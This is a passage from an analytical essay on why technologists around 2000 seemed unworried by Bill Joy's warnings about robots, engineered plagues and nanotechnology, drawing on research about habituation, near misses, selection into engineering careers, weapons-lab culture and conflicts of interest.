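Someone who moves next to a railway and within a few weeks sleeps through the trains has habituated, in the strict sense, to the noise. People in 2000 might have become similarly used to announcements of faster chips and newly decoded genes.

The classic evidence that people are less afraid of familiar things comes from *How safe is safe enough*, by Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues (1978). They asked 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants judged how risky and how beneficial each was, and how much risk would be acceptable. They also rated each on nine characteristics, such as whether it was new, whether people took the risk voluntarily and how much they dreaded it. For a given benefit, they were generally willing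 to accept more risk from old, well-understood hazards than from new, mysterious ones.

This is weaker support for Joy than it first appears. Fischhoff and colleagues compared different hazards at one moment rather than following one hazard as people got used to it. Bicycles are familiar, but anyone can also see from their long record roughly how dangerous they are. In the same group's later work, perceived risk was more closely related to dread than to familiarity.

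The finding could count against Joy's explanation. Self-copying robots and engineered plagues were new and poorly understood in 2000, and nobody would have been exposed to them by choice, so people like the study's 76 participants should have found them especially alarming. Joy's explanation depends on people feeling familiar with things that did not yet exist, which is presumably why he called the familiarity "instant". Films and magazine articles might have created that feeling, but the study did not test this.

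Repetition doesn't always calm people. They tend to overestimate how many deaths are caused by murders and tornadoes, which get a lot of coverage. Joy noted that the public was uneasy about genetically modified food at a time when more than half of the world's soybeans already contained spliced genes. Many people probably didn't know they were eating these soybeans, though.

### A moving standard of what is normal

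People may also notice each change but lose track of how much has changed overall, because they compare the present with the recent past. The best measurement of this comes from a study of weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) uses 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from known places in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted the posts about weather in each county each week, and compared the week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in the 1980s. Temperatures had changed more in some counties than in others, so the researchers could test whether people who had already lived through unusual temperatures posted about them less.

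In the colder part of the year, a week three degrees Celsius colder than the old average at first made people talk more about the weather, but not in counties where such cold had recurred for more than five years in a row. People seemed to judge the weather against what they remembered from two to eight years earlier. They stopped remarking on unusual heat even sooner, though the estimates for heat were less precise.

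The researchers then looked at the emotional tone of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme cold and humid heat made people gloomier even after five to ten years of exposure, long after they had stopped remarking on it. People had stopped noticing, as Joy feared, without any sign of the adaptation Hillis would have hoped for. Moore and colleagues also applied their estimates to a forecast of severe warming over the rest of the century, and found that about a quarter of years would still seem cooler than people had come to expect.

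Engineers in 2000 commonly assumed that computing power doubled every eighteen months. At that rate, the gains look very different depending on the starting point.

| Year | Compared with five years earlier | Compared with 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1990 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1995 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2000 | 10 times | 10,000 times |

Each time an engineer replaced her computer, she saw the same tenfold improvement over the old one, so she had no reason to be more impressed in 2000 than in 1985.

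People's reactions to gradual change also depend on how they learn of it. In experiments that Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues published in 2025, some people saw a graph of a town's rising winter temperatures, and others saw a record of whether its lake had frozen each winter. Those who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more, although both groups saw the same warming. Chess computers also improved gradually for decades, but most people paid attention only when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. If this carries over to technology in general, specialists who follow every small improvement may be less startled than the public, who hear only about the milestones.

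However, the weather study addresses a very different question from Joy's. People who stop posting about the cold may still worry about the climate. They had also felt the cold themselves, whereas nobody in 2000 had experienced a machine takeover.

### Warnings that ended harmlessly

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber ring had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage these rings, but from 1981 engineers found burnt or eroded rings on some of the recovered boosters. Each time, they investigated, calculated that the ring had some margin to spare, and pointed out that a second ring lay behind it. They came to treat damage that the design did not allow for as an acceptable risk, and somewhat worse damage on a later flight then looked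 like only a small departure from experience.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of these decisions and called the process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, most managers followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable in light of the one before it. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. Joy feared a similar process on a larger scale, in which "small, individually sensible advances" added up to great power and great danger.

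One accident cannot show how common the normalisation of deviance is. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) cites a review of 33 studies that found it in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and railways, and argues that AI development is now in the same condition. But people who study it tend to look where something has already gone wrong. They are much less likely to write about the many odd readings that engineers investigated and rightly dismissed.

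Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who has the lucky escape. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and people who worked for NASA to rate a project manager. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck prevented a failure. The participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both very differently from the one who failed.

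In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley had people make the risky decision themselves. In one task, participants ran the daily operations of a vehicle whose wheels might be damaged. Everyone received the same information about the chance of failure, but only some read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it were more willing to take the risk.

It can be reasonable to take comfort from a lucky escape. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a warning sign leads to disaster 1 percent of the time or 30 percent of the time. If she sees the sign ten times and nothing happens, she should think there is only about a 3 percent chance that the higher figure is right. But the participants don't seem to have reasoned this way, because they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of how likely a failure was.

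Past luck has a similar effect even when everyone can see that it predicts nothing. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants guessed the results of five coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. Their options ranged from a guaranteed 25 cents to a bet that paid $8 for guessing all five. Betting on at least three correct guesses had the highest average payoff, regardless of how the first five had gone. But people who had guessed well the first time tended to make riskier bets.

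Near misses can also frighten people. In a later paper, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks after an escape they saw as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened.

By 2000, technologists had already dealt with at least one runaway self-copying program. In November 1988 a student's program spread across the internet much faster than he had intended and clogged perhaps a tenth of the computers connected to it. It infected machines running versions of the Berkeley Unix that Joy had largely written, including some made by his own company. Programmers got rid of it within days. An engineer could see this as proof that people can deal with runaway copying, as Kurzweil later saw computer viruses in general. But she might also worry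 that one student's mistake had disabled thousands of machines, and wonder what would have happened if the program had been designed to destroy data.

### Alarms that came to nothing

People may also discount a warning because they remember earlier ones that came to nothing. In April 2000, the most likely example was the year-2000 computer bug. Many programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Newspapers had predicted that banks and power stations would fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by most estimates, and very little happened on 1 January.

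The experts had warned about what would happen if nobody repaired the programs, so people who later called the warning a false alarm were mistaken. Some overlooked programs did fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received incorrect results from a test for Down's syndrome. Sceptics replied that countries such as Italy had spent much less and also had little trouble. This suggests that some of the money was wasted, though those countries also relied less on computers and could use software that others had already repaired.

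The Y2K bug is a poor explanation for the calm that puzzled Joy, because he had been showing people the Kaczynski passage since 1998, before anyone knew how the start of 2000 would turn out. Programmers also had good reason to know that the danger was real, since they had spent months finding and correcting the faults. Everyone else saw only an uneventful night, so if anyone came to distrust warnings about technology because of the bug, it was probably the public.

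People don't always become cynical after a false alarm. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. The first, Bertha, hit North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter looked for signs that this made South Carolinians less willing to leave when Fran approached soon afterwards, but found none, perhaps because everyone could see that Bertha was a real hurricane that had gone somewhere else.

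AI researchers had a better reason to distrust alarms. I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built before the end of the century. When Joy's essay appeared, less than a year of the century remained and no such machine was close to being built. This was a fair reason to trust the next forecast of thinking machines less, but it was not evidence that the machines would be safe when they did arrive. Biologists could likewise remember the scare over recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

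### Why technologists more than other people?

The public lived through the same decades of technical change, so habituation can explain why technologists were less alarmed only if they were more exposed to that change. They probably were. A chip designer sees every prototype, while her neighbour buys a new computer every few years, so the designer experiences the same progress in smaller, more frequent steps. She also sees many more faults that turn out not to matter.

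But people with a lot of exposure are often more worried than others. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against launching in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Despite their long acquaintance with risk, professional risk assessors surveyed by psychologists rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as more dangerous than ordinary people did, though they rated nuclear power as much less dangerous.

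Habituation doesn't explain the best-known people in Joy's essay well either. A shifting sense of what is normal should calm people who lose sight of the total change, but Kurzweil and Moravec were calm even though they had graphed computing power over most of a century. Joy had designed three microprocessors and watched chips repeatedly double in power, so he should have been as habituated as anyone, yet he was alarmed.

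Habituation explains calm about computers better than calm about robots. Computers had improved steadily, and people could get used to that. Robots were still getting stuck in hallways in 2000, and AI scientists were complaining about slow progress nine years later. Researchers in those fields were more likely to have become used to disappointment, in which case they were calm because they doubted that the next machine would work.

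It is also hard to see how people could be habituated to a danger they had never met. A man who sleeps through the trains near his house will still wake if someone breaks a window. Nobody had encountered a robot that built copies of itself, so if such machines were as different as Joy believed, the thought of them should have caught people's attention. Joy would have to answer that people did not recognise the difference and classed the new machines with other gadgets. They may well have done so, but that is a mistake about what the machines could do, and a person could make it the first time she heard of them, without being habituated to anything.

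Evidence about AI researchers is indirect. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* relies on a review of industries that do not include AI, so applying the review's results to AI laboratories is an argument by analogy. Habituation also implies that a sudden advance should alarm people more than a gradual one. Researchers' opinions did shift after the advances in machine vision and hearing, and again after ChatGPT. But we would expect the same shift if they had been calm because they thought capable machines were far away, since a sudden advance makes such machines seem closer.

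A survey could separate the effect of habituation from that of beliefs about timing by comparing newcomers with veterans who expect dangerous machines by the same date. If the newcomers were still more worried, beliefs about timing could not be the reason, and habituation would become more plausible. The survey would also have to include people who had since left the field, in case the most worried had left first.

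## Who enters technical work and how it shapes them

If the most worried people leave a field or never join it, those who remain will be relatively calm, even if none of them has grown used to the risks. Similarly, basketball players are tall because teams select tall people, not because playing makes them grow. This selection effect could have made roboticists calmer than critics in 2000 without any of them reasoning badly.

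Technical work could also have made people calmer after they joined. Newcomers learn from teachers and colleagues which questions matter and which are someone else's job, and an absorbing problem leaves little time to think about anything else. It is hard to separate the effect of the work from the effect of who chose to enter it, because experienced engineers both chose the field and were shaped by it.

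### How a divided population produces a calm profession

In an example with invented numbers, half of 1,000 students who could become roboticists think intelligent machines would be dangerous. Of the worried students, 10 percent go into robotics, compared with 40 percent of the others. Over the next ten years, half of the worried roboticists and a fifth of the rest leave the field.

| | Worried | Not worried | Share who are worried |
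|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Go into robotics | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| Still there ten years later | 25 | 160 | 14% |

Nobody in the example changes their mind. It is reasonable to avoid building something you think is dangerous and to build something you think will be useful. A journalist who polls the experienced roboticists will find that 86 percent of them aren't worried, but that reflects what they thought as students, before they knew much about robots. The journalist may still report that people who understand robots are not afraid of them. Some of the 25 worried people who left may also become critics, which would further sharpen the contrast between critics and technologists.

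In the 2007 survey, nanotechnology researchers were about half as likely as the public to see self-copying "nanobots" as a risk. If worried students were half as likely as others to go into nanotechnology, that alone would produce a gap of about this size, and a weaker tendency would still contribute to it. The survey can't show whether worried students stayed away, because the researchers answered it only after they had joined the field.

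Few teenagers probably considered machine takeover when choosing a career, though. Joy chose computing because he loved solving problems. As a boy he read Isaac Asimov's robot stories and watched *Star Trek*, and he adopted the show's picture of a future in which ethical humans, not robots, were in charge. If enthusiasm like his draws people into the field, selection for less fearful people is only indirect, and probably weak. People who grew up on science fiction have also encountered more stories about murderous robots than most people have.

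### Do the most concerned students leave?

Leaving a field is easier to study than joining one, because researchers can question students when they arrive and check later who is still there. Angela Bielefeldt, an engineering professor, did this at the University of Colorado Boulder in *Disengaging or Disappearing?* (2017). Earlier interviews with 34 students at four colleges gave her reason to expect that engineering was losing its most socially concerned students. Ten of the 34 had chosen engineering largely to help disadvantaged people, and seven of those ten left within three years, compared with four of the other 24.

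In the new study, first-year students answered nine questions on topics such as whether they wanted a career that involved helping people and whether engineers should take account of a design's wider effects. Bielefeldt compared students who scored in roughly the top quarter with the rest. Among those who started in 2011, 45 percent of the high scorers left engineering, compared with 28 percent of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve, so this is only weak evidence. The gap was smaller among students who started in 2012 and 2014, and slightly reversed among those who started in 2015, whom she had followed for only three semesters.

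Across the four groups, about 37 percent of the high scorers left, compared with 31 percent of the others. High scorers made up 28 percent of the students at the start and 26 percent of those who stayed, so even if the difference is real, it hardly changed the makeup of the student group. In the earlier interviews, none of the students who left gave too few opportunities to help people as their only reason, and many also mentioned dull courses, unsupportive teachers or difficulty with the work.

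Going by Bielefeldt's numbers, ordinary social concern does not seem to drive people out of engineering fast enough to make the profession much calmer by itself. Wanting to help people is different from fearing a technology, though, and a student who thought her subject might end humanity would have a much stronger reason to leave.

### What engineering students learn to care about

Studying engineering may also make students care less about public welfare. The sociologist Erin Cech argued this in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), after following 326 students at four American colleges from their first year until 18 months after graduation.

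The colleges were quite different from one another. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is an elite research university, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst is a large public one, Smith is a women's college and Olin teaches only engineering. *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech 2010), an earlier paper from the same project, reports how large the change was for 245 students who started in 2003. The students rated how important three things were to a successful career, from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important).

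| Importance to a successful career | First year | Third year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |

The combined score fell from 4.35 to 3.89, as if nearly half of the students had moved down by one point. The students also rated, on a four-point scale, how important it was to them personally to improve society, help people in need, be active in their community and promote racial understanding. The average fell from 2.90 in the first year to 2.72 in the fourth.

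Students still thought that ethical responsibilities were important. Their belief that a successful engineer needs to understand the people who use the machines fell the most. This looks more like a narrower idea of the job than a loss of conscience, which fits Cech's account of a professional culture that treats technical work as "real" engineering and social questions as a distraction. An engineer who has absorbed this view can care about safety and still think that the future of humanity is outside her field.

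Students leaving engineering cannot explain the decline, because Cech's 2010 paper covers only those who stayed, and she compared their later answers with their own earlier ones. But something other than engineering could have changed them. Cech had no comparison group of history students, for example, who might also become less idealistic between 18 and 22. The first-year scores were also close to the top of the scale, so they had much more room to fall than to rise.

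Cech's best evidence that the degrees were responsible is that students lost less concern if, in their first year, they thought their programme valued ethics, policy and the humanities. This link was weak, and even combined with students' sex and college, it accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in how much their concern changed. Students also thought their programmes paid slightly more attention to ethical and social issues in the third year than in the first, while their own concern was falling.

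In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, Cech also reported that concern did not recover among graduates who took engineering jobs, and that it differed little between the four colleges. The similarity surprised her because Olin and Smith had tried to teach engineering differently. She suggested that accreditation and the need to look respectable push all programmes towards the same culture. Students simply growing up could also explain the similarity.

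### Inside a weapons laboratory

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied nuclear weapons scientists, whose work could plausibly have ended civilisation. He had been an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco and for years had feared dying in a nuclear war. Then he debated a weapons scientist at a local high school and, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), was struck by how much he liked the man. In 1987 he moved to Livermore, California, and spent two and a half years studying the laboratory that had designed the neutron bomb and the warhead for the MX missile. He wrote about it in *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

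The scientists at Livermore did not fear the weapons they made. Simple political selection doesn't explain their calm, because they weren't all conservatives or militarists. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that three-quarters of them were active Christians, and that an unexpected number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War and the policies of Presidents Reagan and Bush. In the 1980s local churches attacked the laboratory, which was painful for the Christians who worked there.

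Gusterson thought that the laboratory itself changed people. He wrote that it shaped "their fears, their joys, and their excitements" as well as their beliefs, in a passage from the book that the Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes nuclear weapons, reproduces. He saw nuclear tests as rituals of initiation. A bomb that exploded as its designer had calculated presumably also gave her further proof that people could control these weapons.

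Secrecy also shaped the scientists. They could not discuss their work in detail at home, so the people who best understood their days were colleagues who had already accepted the work. Gusterson argued that the secrecy rules made the staff feel loyal to the group and part of a privileged, somewhat isolated elite. The political scientist Debra Rosenthal found something similar at the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories in New Mexico. Classified projects could not appear on a public résumé, and one man told her, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave."

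Some people doubted that the scientists had made their peace with the bomb by thinking about it. Donald King, an administrator who left Livermore and joined the anti-nuclear movement, believed that most employees had simply needed a job and had never thought much about whether the work was moral. Rosenthal complained that at Los Alamos and Sandia the ethics of the work were "never a topic of conversation". Gusterson, however, met many people at Livermore who were deeply convinced they were doing right. Rosenthal and Gusterson may both be correct, since people can be convinced of something they have stopped discussing. King's own career is a small example of selection, because his departure moved a worried employee from the laboratory to its opponents.

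Unlike Cech, Gusterson could not compare the scientists with their younger selves. He met only people who were still in the job, so he would have missed anyone who found the weapons unbearable and stayed away or left. His own case is more interesting because he had not been selected for approving of the weapons, and his opinion of weapons scientists softened after he met one. However, he is only one person, and he did not take up weapons work himself.

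Livermore is also an imperfect model for robotics. Its scientists knew they were making weapons and justified the work as deterrence. Most roboticists in 2000 worked openly, published their results and did not think they were building anything dangerous, so they had no fear to overcome. The studies of students cover engineering in general or, in Bielefeldt's case, a few branches such as civil and environmental engineering. All this research shows what selection and training can do in neighbouring professions, so applying it to AI researchers is an argument by analogy.

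### Absorbed in the problem

Joy knew from experience the "rapture of discovery" that he said kept scientists from seeing the effects of their work. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he often stayed up all night writing code that "argued so strongly to be written". He compared this to Michelangelo's belief that a statue was already inside the stone and only had to be released.

Part of the attraction was that he could quickly find out from a computer whether he was right. This may help explain how absorption in the work keeps people from worrying. A programmer can test a hundred small ideas in a night and get a clear answer to each. If she wonders whether her field will be good for the world in fifty years, she gets no answer, so she goes back to questions that have one without having judged how large the danger is.

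The physicist Freeman Dyson described a stronger attraction in a documentary about the first atomic bomb, which Joy quotes. Dyson said he had felt "the glitter of nuclear weapons" himself, and that it was "irresistible if you come to them as a scientist". He described the thrill of releasing the energy that fuels the stars and lifting a million tons of rock into the sky, and he blamed the resulting "technical arrogance" for much of the trouble that followed. Joy had no time to think about danger at his keyboard, but Dyson was attracted by the same power that made the weapons dangerous, so reminding a physicist of that power would not necessarily put him off.

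In Joy's account of Los Alamos, the physicists first felt fulfilled after Hiroshima because the bomb had worked, and only later felt horror at the deaths. Their absorption in physics had not stopped them from considering an earlier risk of catastrophe, because that risk was a physics problem. Before the first test, Edward Teller calculated that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists took this seriously enough to redo the calculation, which lowered the estimated chance of destroying the world to three in a million. A roboticist in 2000 could not calculate the risk of machine takeover this way, and somebody who enjoys problems with answers might reasonably have found the question unappealing.

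The evidence for this is a few people's memories, and it doesn't distinguish technologists from anyone else, since novelists and historians get absorbed in their work too. Absorption also need not make people calm. Joy was absorbed in the danger when he wrote his essay, which he finished at almost six in the morning after another night without sleep.

### Leaving the danger to bioethicists

Some acquaintances told Joy that bioethicists and other experts were already studying the dangers. They were relying on a division of moral labour, in which some people build the technology and others worry about it. Joy replied that knowing about a danger was no excuse for doing nothing. But the arrangement is often sensible. An engineer who designs car engines does not set speed limits, and most people would not want her to. She can concentrate on engines because other people study accidents and governments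 can act on the findings.

Leaving the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) to specialists could work only if those specialists existed, understood the technology and had some influence over it. Genetics came closest to meeting these conditions. Since 1990 the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all human DNA, had spent a few percent of its American budget on ethical, legal and social questions. Robotics had nothing comparable. A bioethicist might know a lot about consent to medical treatment or the confidentiality of genetic tests and nothing about robots, so the answer Joy got was a poor one for robotics.

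Even a good ethicist usually cannot tell whether a machine will be possible in five years or fifty, so she waits for a warning from the engineers she is supposed to relieve. If they are waiting for her, nobody gives the warning, and each side can take the other's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The arrangement can also discourage people who do worry. Joy asked whether being a generalist should diminish his concerns and decided that it should not, but he was a famous computer scientist, and a magazine was willing to print his essay. A junior programmer with the same fears might easily have concluded that she wasn't qualified to have them. Cech's students seem to have been learning this modesty, since they increasingly left social understanding out of a successful engineer's job.

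### The certainty trough

People who know a machine best also know its faults, so technical people may not be the calmest, despite what everything so far suggests. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh who had earlier studied nuclear missile guidance systems, questioned the common expectation that people closest to a technology trust it most and that ignorant people fear it in *The Certainty Trough* (1998).

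He proposed that doubt is high among the people who make a technology, because they have seen the awkward test results and know which assumptions are shaky. It is lowest among committed users, who depend on the technology and see mainly the finished product and its official performance. It rises again among opponents and people who favour a rival technology. The trough is the low point, where the committed users are, on a graph of doubt against distance from the makers. For example, a missile's guidance engineer doubts its accuracy, the officer who plans to use it has few doubts, and someone who would rather spend the money on bombers has many.

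This doubt is about whether the technology works as its supporters claim. An engineer who doubts that her robot can cross a room has little reason to fear that it will take over the world, but good reason to fear that it will run into somebody. The AI researchers on the 2009 AAAI panel fit this pattern, since they worried more about malfunctions than about a large-scale loss of control.

MacKenzie's certainty trough fits opponents less well. Critics of missiles usually say they will miss, but anyone who fears a machine takeover has to believe the machines will work extremely well. Around 2000, AI had critics of both kinds. Lanier and Dreyfus doubted what computers could do, which puts them on the far side of the trough. Kaczynski began his warning by supposing that computer scientists would succeed in building machines better than people at everything, so doubts about the technology weaken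 his warning. The trough therefore explains why makers disagreed with enthusiasts about robots better than it explains why they disagreed with alarmed critics.

It also suggests that technologists' calm should not last if the machines improve. An engineer who stopped worrying about a robot takeover because her robots kept failing loses that reason for calm when they start to work. Joy, who expected powerful hardware to run unreliable software, could fear both takeover and malfunction.

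### Makers who trust their machines too much

MacKenzie's idea implies that makers are good judges of their own technology. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen disputed this in a 2005 article about computer models of the climate. She observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them, and concluded that modellers were sometimes less able than users to see their models' flaws.

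Some of Lahsen's evidence came from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog hostile to much climate science, quotes her description of meteorologists there who wanted to test the models and complained of the modellers' "fortress mentality". One said the modellers had built themselves "a shell into which external ideas do not enter". Lahsen also described a group of modellers who joked about having a button that would blow up a satellite whenever its data disagreed with their model.

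The joke about destroying the data is poor evidence of blind faith. One reader of the blog pointed out that people who make it know the model might be wrong. The climate modeller Isaac Held replied there that most of his colleagues spent the bulk of their time comparing models with observations and studying the differences. The meteorologists felt shut out, so they were not neutral judges.

Lahsen did not want people to use her article against modellers. In comments on Inkstain's *Trusting the Models* (2006), she agreed that modellers as a group were well aware of the pitfalls. One had told her that it was easy to get a bad name by "pretending to believe what your model gives – or, even, really believing it!" She thought that users of any model or theory have the same weakness, and that nobody, including scientists who work mainly with observations, sees reality directly.

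Her other objection was that makers and users are hard to separate. Many groups contribute to a climate model, and a scientist who writes the part about clouds may only use the part about oceans, which makes her both a maker and a user of the same model. AI systems are similar. A roboticist in 2000 might have written the program that steered her robot but bought its camera and taken its operating system from somebody else, so her doubts about the steering would not make her an expert on the rest.

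If the climate modellers Lahsen studied erred, they did so by trusting their models too much. A roboticist who made the same mistake would overrate her robot's reliability and worry too little about malfunctions. This would not make her too calm about a robot takeover, because overrating a robot's abilities should increase that fear. Roboticists could also discover their mistakes faster than climate modellers could. A climate projection for the end of the century takes decades to check, but a roboticist can see the same afternoon that her robot is stuck in a corridor. She could not check her opinion of the robots of 2030 this way.

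## Money, funding and the cost of speaking out

A roboticist in 2000 could not check her predictions about the robots of 2030, so she could hold a convenient opinion for years without finding out that it was wrong. For many technologists, the convenient opinion was that their work was safe. Joy thought money helped to explain why warnings about the new technologies had received so little publicity. Companies were developing them in what he called an "age of triumphant commercialism", and he thought there was no profit in publicising the dangers.

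Financial pressure might explain why frightened technologists kept quiet. It would explain why others weren't frightened only if it also changed what they believed.

### The boom and the crash

Joy's essay came out just as the stock-market boom was ending. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked on 10 March 2000 at more than twice its level of a year before. Companies paid many programmers partly in stock options, which gave them the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. For example, an engineer with options to buy 10,000 shares at $20 would make $500,000 if the shares reached $70, and nothing if they fell back to $20. She would have a reason not to dwell on the harm her company's products might do, and her colleagues would have a reason to resent her if she talked about it.

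The boom explains silence better in some fields than in others. Internet and biotechnology companies had made many people rich, but hardly anyone was buying mobile robots, and most academic AI researchers lived on salaries and grants.

The crash that followed was a rough test of this explanation. By October 2002 the Nasdaq had lost more than three quarters of its value, and shares in Joy's company, Sun, had lost more than nine tenths. If the hope of getting rich had kept many frightened technologists quiet, some of them should have spoken up once the money was gone. There was no obvious wave of admissions, and the AAAI panel was still comfortable in 2009. The test is weak, though, because people who have just lost their savings may be even more afraid of losing their jobs.

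### Changing what people say, or what they believe

If financial pressure only keeps people from voicing their worries, they should report more worry in anonymous surveys than in public, and speak more openly once they retire. If money also affects what they believe, their anonymous answers should match their public ones, and retirement should change little at first, because people rarely drop an opinion they have defended for thirty years.

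There are clear cases of money affecting speech. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. A company would not need such an agreement if its employees' beliefs always matched its interests, but this case shows only what one company did long after 2000.

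Criticism made after retirement is harder to interpret. General Lee Butler commanded the United States' strategic nuclear forces until 1994, and in 1996 he publicly called for the abolition of nuclear weapons. He might have kept his doubts to himself while in uniform. But his views might also have changed, since the Soviet Union had collapsed in 1991 and retirement gave him time to think.

Experiments can more cleanly separate what people say from what they believe. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) compared the public statements and private judgements of people affiliated with someone who had a stake in the answer. The affiliation biased both, even when people had clear incentives to be objective in private, so they seem to have believed their own biased assessments.

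Having to argue for a position can have a similar effect. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, where chance decides which side each team must defend. Debaters' beliefs about the facts shifted towards the side they had drawn. Because the sides were random, the debaters' earlier opinions cannot explain the shift. Neither an hour of hearing both sides nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed the effect.

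The debaters' views shifted less than those of participants in laboratory studies, and nobody's career depended on the motion. An engineer who spends ten years telling investors that her robots are safe has much more practice at persuading herself. She also sees how the robots behave, which should correct her views on everyday accidents, but she can't learn much from it about a machine takeover.

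People affected in this way may not feel dishonest. After a series of American financial scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realize how much a conflict of interest has compromised them. If they are right, asking technologists whether money has influenced them will tell us very little about whether it has.

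### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists provide some of the best evidence that opinions about danger vary by employer. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic published the first of several surveys in 1992. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version of their paper by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, describes how 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, answered the same questionnaire. Toxicologists who worked for industry thought chemicals were more benign than their colleagues in universities and government did.

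The clearest difference was over the statement that if a study produces evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. *Intuitive Toxicology II* repeated the question in Canada, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) repeated it in Britain, where 312 of 857 toxicologists replied. The table shows how many agreed.

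| Employer | United States | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 22.0% | 42.1% | 29.7% |
| Universities | 48.9% | 58.3% | 39.3% |
| Government | 52.7% | 56.4% | 35.2% |

Chance alone could have produced the gap in Canada, where each group had only 37 to 60 people, or the one in Britain, but it is less likely to have put industry lowest in all three countries.

In Britain, about 52 percent of the industrial toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 37 percent of academics. But when the statement mentioned evidence of cancer, agreement fell by 22 percentage points in industry and 15 in government, while it rose slightly among academics. In Canada it fell by 26 points in industry and by 12 or 13 in government and academia. We would expect this pattern if people look harder for faults in a test when its result is unwelcome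 to their employer.

Doubt about animal cancer tests also has a respectable scientific basis. Researchers usually give the animals enormous doses, which can cause cancer by damaging tissue in ways that small doses would not. More than 85 percent of all the British toxicologists surveyed thought that animal studies overestimate human risk for this reason. Industrial toxicologists also did more product testing than academics, so they may have better understood the weaknesses of cancer tests. The surveys can't show which group was right.

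### Nuclear waste in Colorado and New Mexico

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, found something similar among 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those at universities or in state and local government tended to see greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than business consultants and those at federal organisations or private research laboratories did. The difference remained when the researchers took account of each person's field. Life scientists were also more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers, and more strongly opposed to imposing risks on people without their consent.

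A stake in nuclear work might explain the split between federal scientists and state and local ones, since the federal government ran the nuclear weapons laboratories. A general respect for authority would not obviously explain it. But the survey included about a thousand people, so even a fairly modest difference would be statistically significant.

*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, appears to describe the same group of scientists. They were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities. About two thirds of those who received the questionnaire returned it. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs nuclear weapons, paid for the survey.

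Only 28 percent of the scientists thought that transporting nuclear waste posed "extreme" risk or "a lot of risk", compared with 65 percent of the general public. Members of local business associations saw slightly more risk than the scientists did at every stage, from generating nuclear power to burying the waste, so sympathy with business is unlikely to be the main reason scientists were calmer than the public.

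### Why the employer does not settle it

The differences between employers could partly be a selection effect. A chemist who believes that pesticides are poisoning children is unlikely to seek or get a job at a pesticide company.

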